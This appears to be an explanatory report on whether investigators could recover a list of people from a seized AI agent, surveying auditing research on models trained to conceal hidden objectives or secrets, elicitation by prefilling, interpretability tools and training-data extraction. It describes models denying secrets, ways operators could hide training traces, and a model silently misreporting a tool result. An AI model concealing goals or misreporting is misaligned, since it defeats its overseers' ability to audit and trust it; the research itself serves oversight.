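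The auditors knew none of this. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million pieces of general text. About 450 of these, or one in 10,000, discussed the fictional biases. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies. To pass, a team had to identify more than 90 per cent of the biases and explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with lines about the poem itself.

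Two teams made progress with prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. One opening was "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and some of the continuations mentioned reward models. A model that would refuse a direct question may still complete a sentence like this, because a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

Two teams also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes the activations for one token, h, and splits them into recognisable parts:

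h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. For any one token nearly every f is zero, so researchers need to examine only a few features. They work out what a feature represents by reading the training texts in which it is strongest. One auditor entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." One of the features active on that sentence was strongest in the invented documents about reward models.

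| Team | Access | What led it to the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | SAE features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefilling and SAE features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Prefilling, then keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Messages and replies only | Never found them | Over 70 |

### Why the fourth team failed

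Access to the training data made the biggest difference. All three successful teams found the invented documents and could then read about the biases or ask the model to list them. Team 3 had the weights but used the model only by prompting it, which the fourth team could also do.

The SAEs may have mattered less than the first team's 90-minute win suggests. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that auditor's sentence found the same documents without using the model. SAEs did better when researchers started from an omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching for similar text found only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases.

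The fourth team noticed many of the model's quirks and saw that it rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. But the team couldn't rule out other explanations, such as direct training on each quirk, and it identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. With only four teams of different sizes, the game can't show precisely how much each kind of access helps.

The fourth team could have succeeded with the right question. The invented documents attributed the biases to a fictional Oxford study, and when Marks and colleagues asked the model about that study by name, it could list all 52. This is the game's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to recover a roster. If an operator's training data called the 40 people "the Mill Street team", a question using that phrase might get the model to list them.

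However, the biases were easier to recover than a roster would be. They were described in many of the model's training documents, and a paraphrase of a bias is as good as the original wording. Agnes's phone number might occur only a few times in the training data, and every digit would have to be right. The red team could also check the model's answer against the true list of biases.

If investigators had the operator's training data, as the three successful teams did, they could read the names there without auditing the model. Investigators with only the model would be closer to the fourth team's position, although a seized copy of the weights would let them use more techniques than that team could.

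### A secret word, a secret instruction and a user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested such techniques on three families of models that use a secret but deny knowing it:

- The first family gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never says it. The word does not appear in the training data, so the model has to work it out from 300 conversations full of hints.
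- The second follows an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, and refuses to decode it. This secret is in the context, and the weights hold only the habit of obeying and concealing it.
- The third gives advice that assumes the user is a woman, or in other versions a man, and denies knowing the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller model that was told what kind of secret to look for and given the output of one technique at a time. In the hardest version of the test, the prompts asked for the secret directly, and the audited models mostly refused to answer.

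One technique was prefilling the target model's response with openings such as "My secret is:". In a variant, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own. The model had been trained to keep the secret when answering as the assistant, but that training may not carry over when it writes as someone else.

The logit lens looks inside the model. A model's final step turns the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer:

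p = softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the list of activations at layer l, norm rescales it, W_U converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. While one model was generating a denial that it knew the user's gender, the most likely tokens in a middle layer included words associated with women.

| | Secret word | Secret instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
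| Where the secret is | Weights | Context | Weights |
| What the auditor had to produce | The word, in one guess | The instruction, in five guesses | One of two answers |
| Prefilling, when asked directly | Mostly failed | Over 90 per cent | Over 90 per cent |
| Logit lens and SAEs, when asked directly | Mostly failed | Some improvement | Some improvement |

Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent on gender. The secret word was the closest of the three to a name and the hardest to extract. Cywiński and colleagues think this was because training had strongly suppressed that particular English word. Prefilling worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language. An investigator might similarly ask for a phone number spelled out in words, in case the operator had trained the model to withhold only digits.

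The logit lens and SAEs did less well on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so in most such refusals the activations may contain no trace of it. Both techniques helped more when the model was doing its normal job, such as giving a hint about the word. Someone looking for Agnes would therefore want to examine the activations while the model handled a delivery she might make, not while it refused to name its couriers.

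An earlier draft of the same study overstated how well the internal techniques worked. Its models for the word and the gender had trained on almost nothing except their secrets, which left unusually strong traces in the activations. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training, and the internal techniques lost their advantage on the secret word.

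### What happened with 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared audit tools on a larger set of models in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into a 70-billion-parameter model in two ways, using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then applied each of two kinds of secrecy training separately to every result, which produced 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

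Audits that used only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many different fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Prefilling, which supplies the start of the target's reply, reached 51.6 per cent when a model generated the openings automatically, but did not help when the auditor had to think of its own.

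Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The best tool found 86.6 per cent of behaviours in models that had learned from documents and received the weaker secrecy training. In models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The facts in a dataset of recruits would probably be explicit, as they were in the documents, which might make them easier to extract. But an operator could use the stronger secrecy training to protect the names.

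SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit overall. SAEs helped in some cases, such as a model with a bias against regulating AI, where they raised successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Another tool altered the activations to make honest answers more likely, but it cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. Pressing a model to name its couriers could similarly produce the names of people who never worked for the agent.

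One of the successes suggests a better way to recover recruits' names. A target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. When the auditor had the target write the user's side of a conversation, the users it invented often claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in its training data had. If an operator had trained a model on the agent's message logs, the same method might produce messages that open with a courier's name and a locker number.

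Other methods help show that a model has a secret without revealing what it is. *Seamless Deception* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts from a model's short stories on unrelated subjects whether the model is concealing knowledge. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a small part of an adapter on examples of a suspected behaviour, which reveals whether the model already had it. They have not compared this method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also has to know what behaviour to suspect. The method could not be used in the same way to find an unknown name, because the auditor would need the name to write the examples.

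### Comparing the altered model with the original

Investigators who have the weights can also compare them with the published model the operator started from. If the two are identical, nobody has trained the roster into that model. Investigators need to use the same release in the same format, because compressing a model to save memory also changes its weights. They should also check for separate adapter files, since an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged.

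If the weights differ, the comparison shows that something changed but not what the model learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a way to get more from the comparison. They ran the original and the altered model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and computed the average difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

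δⱼ = average of (hⱼ altered − hⱼ original)

Here hⱼ is the list of activations at token j in a middle layer. The texts were unrelated to the extra training, but δ still carried traces of it. The researchers translated δ into tokens with the logit lens and a similar tool. They also added a multiple of δ to the altered model's activations as it generated text, which pushed its output towards the subject of the extra training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary", and with δ added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a baking manual.

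An auditor based on GPT-5 used this information on 33 altered models, with up to five prompts for each. It identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of them and gave a detailed, mostly correct description for 30 per cent. When it had 50 prompts but no activation differences, those figures were 39 per cent and 1 per cent.

For the hypothetical case, the drop from 91 to 30 per cent matters most. Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces come from what all the training examples have in common. If an operator trained a model on data about 40 couriers, the examples would share words such as "parcel", "locker" and "payment", which might show up clearly in δ. Each person's name and phone number would appear in only a small part of the data, so the method would be much less likely to reveal them.

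An operator could also weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training material. When Minder and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary web text, their auditor could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the original material. Some of the models learned the false facts less well, so hiding a roster this way might make the agent worse at remembering it.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes an altered model describe its own alterations. Their method has three steps:

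1. Train thousands of copies of one model, each on a different known topic.
2. Train a single reading adapter so that, when attached to any of these copies, it leads the copy to answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
3. Attach the reading adapter to a copy it has not encountered and ask the same question.

The second step minimises the average error

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(Mᵢ ⊕ A, q, yᵢ)

where Mᵢ is one of the n altered copies, A is the reading adapter, ⊕ means attaching it, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer.

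Each copy mentioned its topic only when a message contained a secret trigger, such as a code beginning with particular digits. Without being given the trigger, the reading adapter scored 4.76 on a 1-to-5 scale of similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38 for asking each copy 20 ordinary questions. The adapter could help investigators if an operator had trained a model to discuss its couriers only after receiving a password.

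In a second experiment, each copy had learned 100 news stories about a single event, and another reading adapter recovered the headline that the stories shared. But an adapter trained to name topics was useless for headlines, and vice versa. To read a roster, investigators would probably need to invent thousands of rosters, train a copy of the model on each, and then train a new reading adapter. Even then, a similarity score would be the wrong measure, because "Agnes Holubova, courier" is very similar to "Agnes Holub, courier" but could lead the police to a different woman.

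### From one secret to 40 exact entries

These secrets contain far less information than a roster. A user's gender, with two possible answers, is one bit, and a single-token secret word is at most 18 bits. A nine-digit phone number with random digits is about 30 bits, so a roster of 40 people would have about 1,200 bits in phone numbers, without the names.

Most of the secrets also affected the model's behaviour, which gave auditors clues. A model that hints at "gold" talks about metal and jewellery, and one that favours Russia will eventually do so in a conversation about sanctions. The seventh digit of Agnes's phone number provides no such clue, because the agent would treat her the same whether it was a 3 or an 8.

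The internal tools have a similar difficulty with names. An SAE has a limited set of features, normally learned from general text, so it may well have one for deliveries but is unlikely to have one for a particular private courier. The logit lens shows single tokens, but an unusual surname usually spans several. An investigator might see the first piece of "Holub" among the most likely tokens and have no reason to think it matters.

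The tests also set a lower standard for success than a criminal investigation would need. AuditBench counted an audit as successful if one of ten guesses was right, but in a search for recruits the nine wrong guesses could be innocent people. An auditor who found 90 per cent of the biases in Anthropic's game had nearly passed, whereas a list with 90 per cent of the 40 recruits would leave out four people. The investigators might not know that there were 40, in which case they could not tell when to stop.

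### Extracting personal details from training data

Research on memorised training data deals with exact strings, so it comes closer to the problem of a roster. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) sets out a common test. The researcher gives the model a passage c from the training data that stops just before a personal detail s. The detail is extractable if

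s = argmaxₛ′ P(s′ | c)

which means that, of all the strings s′ of the same length, the model gives the highest probability to the real one.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, using 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the web text used to train the Pythia models. The version with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced about 66 of them (13.6 per cent) exactly. The smallest version, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent. These details were a tiny part of the training text, so a model trained specifically on 40 people would probably retain more.

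Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) ran what appears to be the closest experiment to a planted roster, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They used emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal correspondence became public after it collapsed. They mixed 2,000 emails that contained phone numbers with 14,500 others and trained adapters on two small models. They then gave each model the text that preceded a phone number and checked whether it completed the number correctly.

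| Times the email occurred in the training data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers recovered from Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Numbers recovered from Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

At these rates, investigators could expect to recover between 13 and 38 of the 40 recruits' phone numbers. Even at the highest rate, all 40 would be correct only about one time in ten, if the errors were independent. The training may also have had less effect than the table suggests, because the Enron emails have been online for years and some of the numbers may already have been in the models' earlier training data.

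The larger problem is that investigators would need the text before each number, and anyone who has the start of an operator's training example will usually have the rest of it, including the number. The method would be most useful with a damaged or redacted file, such as a contact list that still has the names but is missing the phone numbers. Investigators could give the model each surviving line and ask it for the missing number.

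The model's probabilities would help auditors decide which numbers to check first. When Al Sahili and colleagues compared a correct number with an incorrect one, the model had given the correct number the higher probability about 91 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to rank leads, but not to confirm any single number. In a separate test on passages from an older model's training data, the best method identified only about 41 per cent of the correct answers when set to accept 5 per cent of the wrong ones.

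### Starting without any names

A model can produce real personal details without a specific cue. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an older model whose training data included the Enron emails. In each run, the researchers gave it an empty email header 5,000 times, with nothing after "From", "To" and "Subject". The replies contained an average of 374 different addresses per run that occur in those emails. Investigators could do the same with the format of the agent's own records, such as an empty contact card or the header of a Telegram message.

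Real details would be hard to tell from invented ones. The same study notes that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" nearly always produces something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. The researchers could count the real addresses because they had the training data, which investigators with a seized system would lack. Prefilling has the same drawback, since a model made to continue "The couriers who worked for me were" will probably supply names even if it has never learned any.

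Asking the model repeatedly and keeping the names that recur would not separate recruits' real names from invented ones, because even a name that appears in every answer could be one the model tends to invent. In Anthropic's game, the third team found one of the invented documents partly by luck, after searching the training data for a fictional person called Carlos Mendoza. The name turned up in unrelated places because it is one of those Anthropic's models tend to use when they invent people.

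Some correct answers are guesses. A model given Agnes Holub's name and employer might work out her email address from the usual pattern without having memorised it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examines reports of leaked personal details while controlling for such cues. A correct phone number with random digits is better evidence of memorisation, because a name gives no clue to the digits.

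### Has anyone recovered a planted list of people?

Researchers have planted lists of people in models and recovered them, but mainly by supplying a cue for each entry. Al Sahili and colleagues supplied the text of each email, and Xu and colleagues supplied each name in their phone-book tests. No well-known experiment appears to have tested whether auditors who began with no names could recover everyone on a private list.

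Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train adapters on invented rosters of 40 people, add secrecy training to some of them, and give the models to auditors who did not know how many names to look for. They could then count how many people on the roster the auditors found and how many names they reported that were not on it. Including models that had never learned a roster would show how often auditors produce a convincing list when there are no names to find.

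Investigators would have a better chance if they already knew some of the recruits. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) mentions an earlier attack that trains a model further on a few leaked pairs of people and their details, to make it disclose others. If investigators had identified ten of the 40 from payment records, they could train a copy of the seized model to answer questions about those ten and then ask it about the rest. They would have to keep the original weights untouched, because the extra training could overwrite some of the remaining names. It could also teach the model to answer confidently about people who were never in its training data.

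## Do tools that read a model's internals help with what is in its context or its files?

Some tools that read a model's internals can detect information in its context as well as what training has put into its weights, but none can detect what is in a file that the model is not processing. In most cases, investigators would still gain little from using these tools on the context, because names appear there as text that they can usually read directly.

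The difference comes from what each technique examines. For the token at position t, a model computes activations

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens of the context so far and θ is the weights. Conversation with Agnes Holub leaves θ unchanged, so comparing weights cannot reveal her name unless someone trained it in. The activations do depend on her once one of her messages is in the context. A note about her on the disk affects neither θ nor h until the harness loads it.

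In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a second model to answer questions in ordinary language about a model's activations. One use was to uncover system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a context. Those instructions are not in the weights, so reading activations can reveal information that comparing weights cannot.

These tools have to read a model's activations while it is processing the context. After the machine has been switched off, investigators can recreate the activations only if they have the same text to run through the model again.

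### How a natural-language autoencoder works

Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each one from two language models that began as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation for a single token and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training reduces the average error

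L = E ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

where h is the activation, AV(h) is the verbalizer's description and AR turns that description back into numbers.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and summarises what a model would need in order to predict the next words. Both halves of the NLA learn from these summaries, so the verbalizer starts out writing readable English.
2. The verbalizer describes activations from new text, and the reconstructor converts the descriptions back into numbers. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with small errors more likely, while the reconstructor also learns to use them better.

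The reconstructions captured 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations after the first stage and 60 to 80 per cent by the end.

The formula does not require a description to be true, but the descriptions became more informative during training, including about user traits that the context implied, such as gender or occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of this kind.

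If Agnes wrote that the Mill Street locker was full, an investigator could pick several tokens in her message and get a description for each. The descriptions might mention a parcel delivery, a storage problem and a reply offering another location, but the investigator could learn all of this more easily by reading the message.

### A user whom Claude treated as Russian

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian well before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

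Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

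The NLA had detected an unwritten guess about a person, but the guess was based on spurious cues. An investigator who treated it as a fact about the user could have started searching for a nonexistent Russian user.

The NLA may also have been unnecessary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) re-examined four case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published, including this one. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the model's behaviour alone.

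### Correct themes and invented names

NLAs often get the subject of a text right and the details wrong. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives another example, in which the text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes and the NLA's description placed it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

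A description of Agnes's message might correctly refer to a courier but get her surname wrong, which is the worst kind of error for someone trying to recover a list of names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, though recurrence is only a rough guide.

The reconstructor seems to be an unreliable check on descriptions, even though a false description ought to produce the wrong numbers. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the check more directly by falsifying one claim in each description. Software then had to pick out the matching activation from 40 candidates. It succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with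 the original descriptions and 94.9 per cent with the falsified ones. Changing "Holub" to "Holubova" could therefore leave the reconstruction almost as good as before.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models. Lek, Xia and colleagues found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) that standard training added more unsupported details. They propose a different training signal that slows this growth in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

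Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the NLA's descriptions with the source text and reward accurate claims. When they applied this reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, partly because it became vaguer. For example, it described the Korean event as taking place in a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate with much less loss of detail. This improves the NLA's accuracy in general, but an investigator would still need the source text or some other record to check a particular name.

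The computation required is another obstacle. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The hypothetical agent and its contacts produce that much text in half a day. Describing all 3.64 million tokens of their correspondence would take about 1.8 billion tokens of output.

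Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens. This improved results for information spread across a passage but worsened them for information concentrated at one point, which probably includes a surname that occurs once in a long message.

### Decoding a user's age, gender and class

Simpler tools detect one trait each. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained such tools on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They used GPT-3.5 and the Llama model to generate 13,900 conversations with users of a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. After the user's last message, they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the activations at that sentence's final token.

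They then trained a linear probe for each category, using 80 per cent of the conversations and testing it on the rest:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x's are the 5,120 numbers in the activation, the θ's are the probe's weights, and σ turns the weighted sum of the x's into a probability. In the best layers, the probes identified age group correctly 98 per cent of the time, socioeconomic status 97 per cent, education 96 per cent and gender 94 per cent.

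Chen and colleagues also changed the activations to see how the answers would change. When they shifted the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before the change. This is better evidence than the accuracy figures that the model uses such information, because a probe can detect a pattern that has no effect on the output.

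In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that the accuracy figures reveal little about the model. Without using any activations, a program that counted short sequences of words in the same conversations identified the traits with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy. Every probe that Chen and colleagues had trained to read traits scored within the margin of error of this result. The invented users had been written to reveal their traits, so the test could not show whether the model had an internal picture of the user. Some probes do outperform word counting. For example, probes trained on true and false statements about numbers classified translations with 97 per cent accuracy, whereas word counting did no better than chance.

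Other experiments have used less obvious cues. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) began with 2,500 invented dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class, and reports that models also infer such traits from hints. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that OLMo and Gemma sometimes clearly tailored their answers to a user's age without mentioning it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* describes a newer tool that answers questions about activations and can also reveal users' traits.

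The most recent test is the most useful for deciding whether these tools would help an investigator. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay had. They used real texts and removed those that stated the answer. The model did better on almost every phrasing of the questions when it received NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it received the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model could not easily report.

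Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with the descriptions. Investigators who have Agnes's messages and want to know her first language would do better to give the messages to a stronger model. Knowing her first language would narrow the search but not identify her.

### Why trained-in secrets are easier to notice

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether activation reading helps explain behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

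They collected many experiments like this and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Sometimes Opus had only the transcript, and sometimes it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a model that answers questions about activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better ways of using them failed.

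The same kinds of tool had helped in experiments with trained-in secrets. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because such a secret appears in the activations but not in the prompt. If the activations contain "gold" while the user is asking about the weather, "gold" stands out. In ordinary use, the cause of a behaviour is already in the prompt, so a description that repeats it adds nothing. A useful description would have to connect the cause to the behaviour, and the NLA's descriptions did this explicitly for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered.

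The same reasoning suggests a limited use for activation reading in the hypothetical case. If "Mill Street" appeared repeatedly in the descriptions when neither the prompt nor any loaded note mentioned it, investigators would have a reason to look for extra training. If a note in the context mentioned Mill Street, they would learn nothing new from seeing it in the descriptions. The descriptions also probably wouldn't explain why the agent chose Agnes for an errand, even if they mentioned her and the errand.

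### Identities, vectors and private labels

Reading a model's activations could help when the model has inferred an identity that nobody wrote down. Researchers have demonstrated this for broad traits, such as the native language of an essay's writer. Extending it to a particular person is an inference. A model that had worked out who Agnes was from the clues about the hospital and the bakery might represent her name internally without writing it. If it had needed a web search to identify her, the search would leave a record.

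Investigators might also find memory that an agent had saved as vectors instead of text. In laboratory tests, the collision attack already recovers text from KV caches. An NLA is a less obvious tool for this, because it reads the activations of one layer, while KV caches and compressed memories store numbers in other formats. Someone could probably train a similar tool for a new format, but it might still invent names. The training would also take a lot of computing power. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

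Private labels are harder to assess. Suppose the notes call Agnes "Heron" and never use her name. The agent can use the label only if its records link it to her or contain enough clues to work out the link again. Investigators should therefore look for a contact entry or an old message that connects "Heron" to a Telegram account. The agent may never have needed her real name, in which case reading its activations would not reveal it.

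The exception is a link that someone trained into the weights. The notes would then be incomplete without that particular model, and techniques for finding trained-in secrets would become relevant, though they might not recover the link reliably.

### Questioning a reassembled agent

If investigators have the agent's files and access to the same model, they could rebuild the system on an isolated machine. They would use a copy of the files, the same version of the harness, and dummy tools that record any attempt to send a message or a payment. Then they could ask the system, "Who is Heron?"

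Questioning the reassembled agent might save investigators time, because it could gather scattered notes, decipher its own abbreviations and point to an old conversation that a keyword search had missed. Running it would also show which notes the harness retrieves for a given question. Investigators would otherwise have to work this out from the code.

They could also run experiments. If they removed the note about Tuesdays and the agent began choosing Agnes for Tuesday deliveries, that would be evidence that the note affected its choices. They would need to run each version many times, as in the Gemma example. The results would show how the system behaves with those records, which may differ from what happened in March.

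The agent's explanation of a past decision would be a new interpretation of the records, so it could be honest and still wrong. Suppose the agent chose Agnes for a job in March and learned in May that she knew the night guard. If questioned in June with both notes in its context, it might answer that it had chosen her because of the guard. The weights hold no memory of the March decision against which the model could check this answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same problem with asking a model follow-up questions, because the model can then combine clues that it had not combined when it first responded.

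Using the same model to read the files may not help much. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did itself, so the researchers found no evidence that either model had special access to its own workings. They note that earlier studies had mixed results. Unless the operator has trained the model on the contacts, a more capable model may read the same files better.

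The reassembled agent might also report something different from what it finds. In another case from Anthropic's audit, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, the correct answer, without mentioning the tool's result. NLA descriptions and a separate analysis indicated that it had already worked out 491 itself. This may be harmless with a sum, but not if the agent replaces an unexpected phone number from a database with a more plausible one.

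An NLA might sometimes detect that the agent is making up an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that lacked necessary information, and kept the cases in which it invented that information. Descriptions of its activations sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". Their grader wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of descriptions from transcripts without inventions, but the results varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare NLAs. Searching the seized files for the phone number would be simpler.

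If investigators had the complete context from the March decision and the same weights, they could rerun the computation and read the activations as it ran. In principle, this would come closer to what the model represented at the time than any answer it gave when asked later. But harnesses such as OpenClaw do not save the exact context, and small differences can matter. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, minor changes in the prompt or in how the hardware carried out the arithmetic made Opus 4.6 switch between odd and even numbers.

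The table shows what each technique could recover from each place, assuming that investigators have the access it requires.

| Technique | Weights | Context | Text files and databases | Memory saved as vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Evidence of extra training, and often its subject | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Questioning the model | Some trained-in secrets | Often the right answer, with some errors | Only what the harness loads | The gist, in tests on KV caches |
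| Activation reading | Some trained-in secrets | Themes and broad traits; names are unreliable | Only what the harness loads | Possibly themes, with a tool trained for the format |
| Matching vectors to text | Nothing | Nearly all the text, if the KV cache survives | Not needed | Nearly all the text, in tests on KV caches |
| Reading the records | Any training data left on the disk | Whatever the harness saved | Everything that is not encrypted or deleted | Nothing readable |

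## How can an investigator tell where an answer about a person came from?

An investigator can trace an answer by ruling out its possible sources one at a time. If a seized agent answers that Agnes Holub collects parcels on Mill Street, her name could have come from the weights, a note that the harness loaded or the question itself. The model could also have made it up. The source matters because investigators can date a note and compare it with other records, while an invented name may belong to nobody or to an innocent person.

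### When did the weights last change?

Weights cannot contain anything that happened after their last change. If a developer published a model on 15 January and nobody has altered the operator's copy, the message Agnes sent on 12 March about Tuesdays is not in its weights. An agent that mentions her Tuesdays must have either guessed or found them in its context, which includes anything the harness loaded from files. It could plausibly guess a day of the week correctly, but not a nine-digit phone number that Agnes first got in February.

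The date test applies only to individual facts about a person. Agnes existed before January, so her name may be on a web page that the developer used in training. A model could name her, and even her old employer, without having learned anything from the operation.

The hard part is establishing when the weights last changed. Downloading or copying a file can give it a new timestamp, and anyone with access to the machine can set a false one. A checksum that the developer published at the time is better evidence if the seized file matches it. For a hosted model, investigators need the provider's records of which version answered and whether the operator paid for extra training. If the agent runs on an experimental design that updates its weights during use, the test rules out almost nothing, because the last change may have come minutes before the seizure.

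### Do the weights match a public release?

If every weight matches a release that an independent developer published before the operation began, the weights contain nothing from the operation. The developer has to be independent because an operator could train a model on the list of recruits, publish the model under a new name and then use an identical copy.

The quickest way to compare two copies of a model's weights is by checksum. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by many computers in different places. Each computer that downloads the weights calculates a checksum of the assembled file and compares it with the checksum from the training computers. If the two match, the files are the same for all practical purposes.

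Different checksums do not prove that the weights differ, because a model file can also contain other data. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark for neural networks that solve physics equations, reports that removing identifying details and leftover training data from its model files before publication changed the checksums but not the models' parameters. When checksums differ, investigators therefore have to compare the parameters directly. *BrainSurgery* (2026) includes a short program that opens two models, lists any tensors (the grids of numbers that make up a model) that only one of them has, and checks the rest for differences in shape, number format and value.

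If the operator compressed the model, which rounds its weights, investigators can compress the public release with the same software and settings, then compare the two copies number by number. If they cannot reproduce the conversion, they can check whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding. For example, if the software rounds to the nearest 0.01, no weight should move by more than 0.005. This check gives weaker evidence than an exact match, because extra training can also change weights by tiny amounts.

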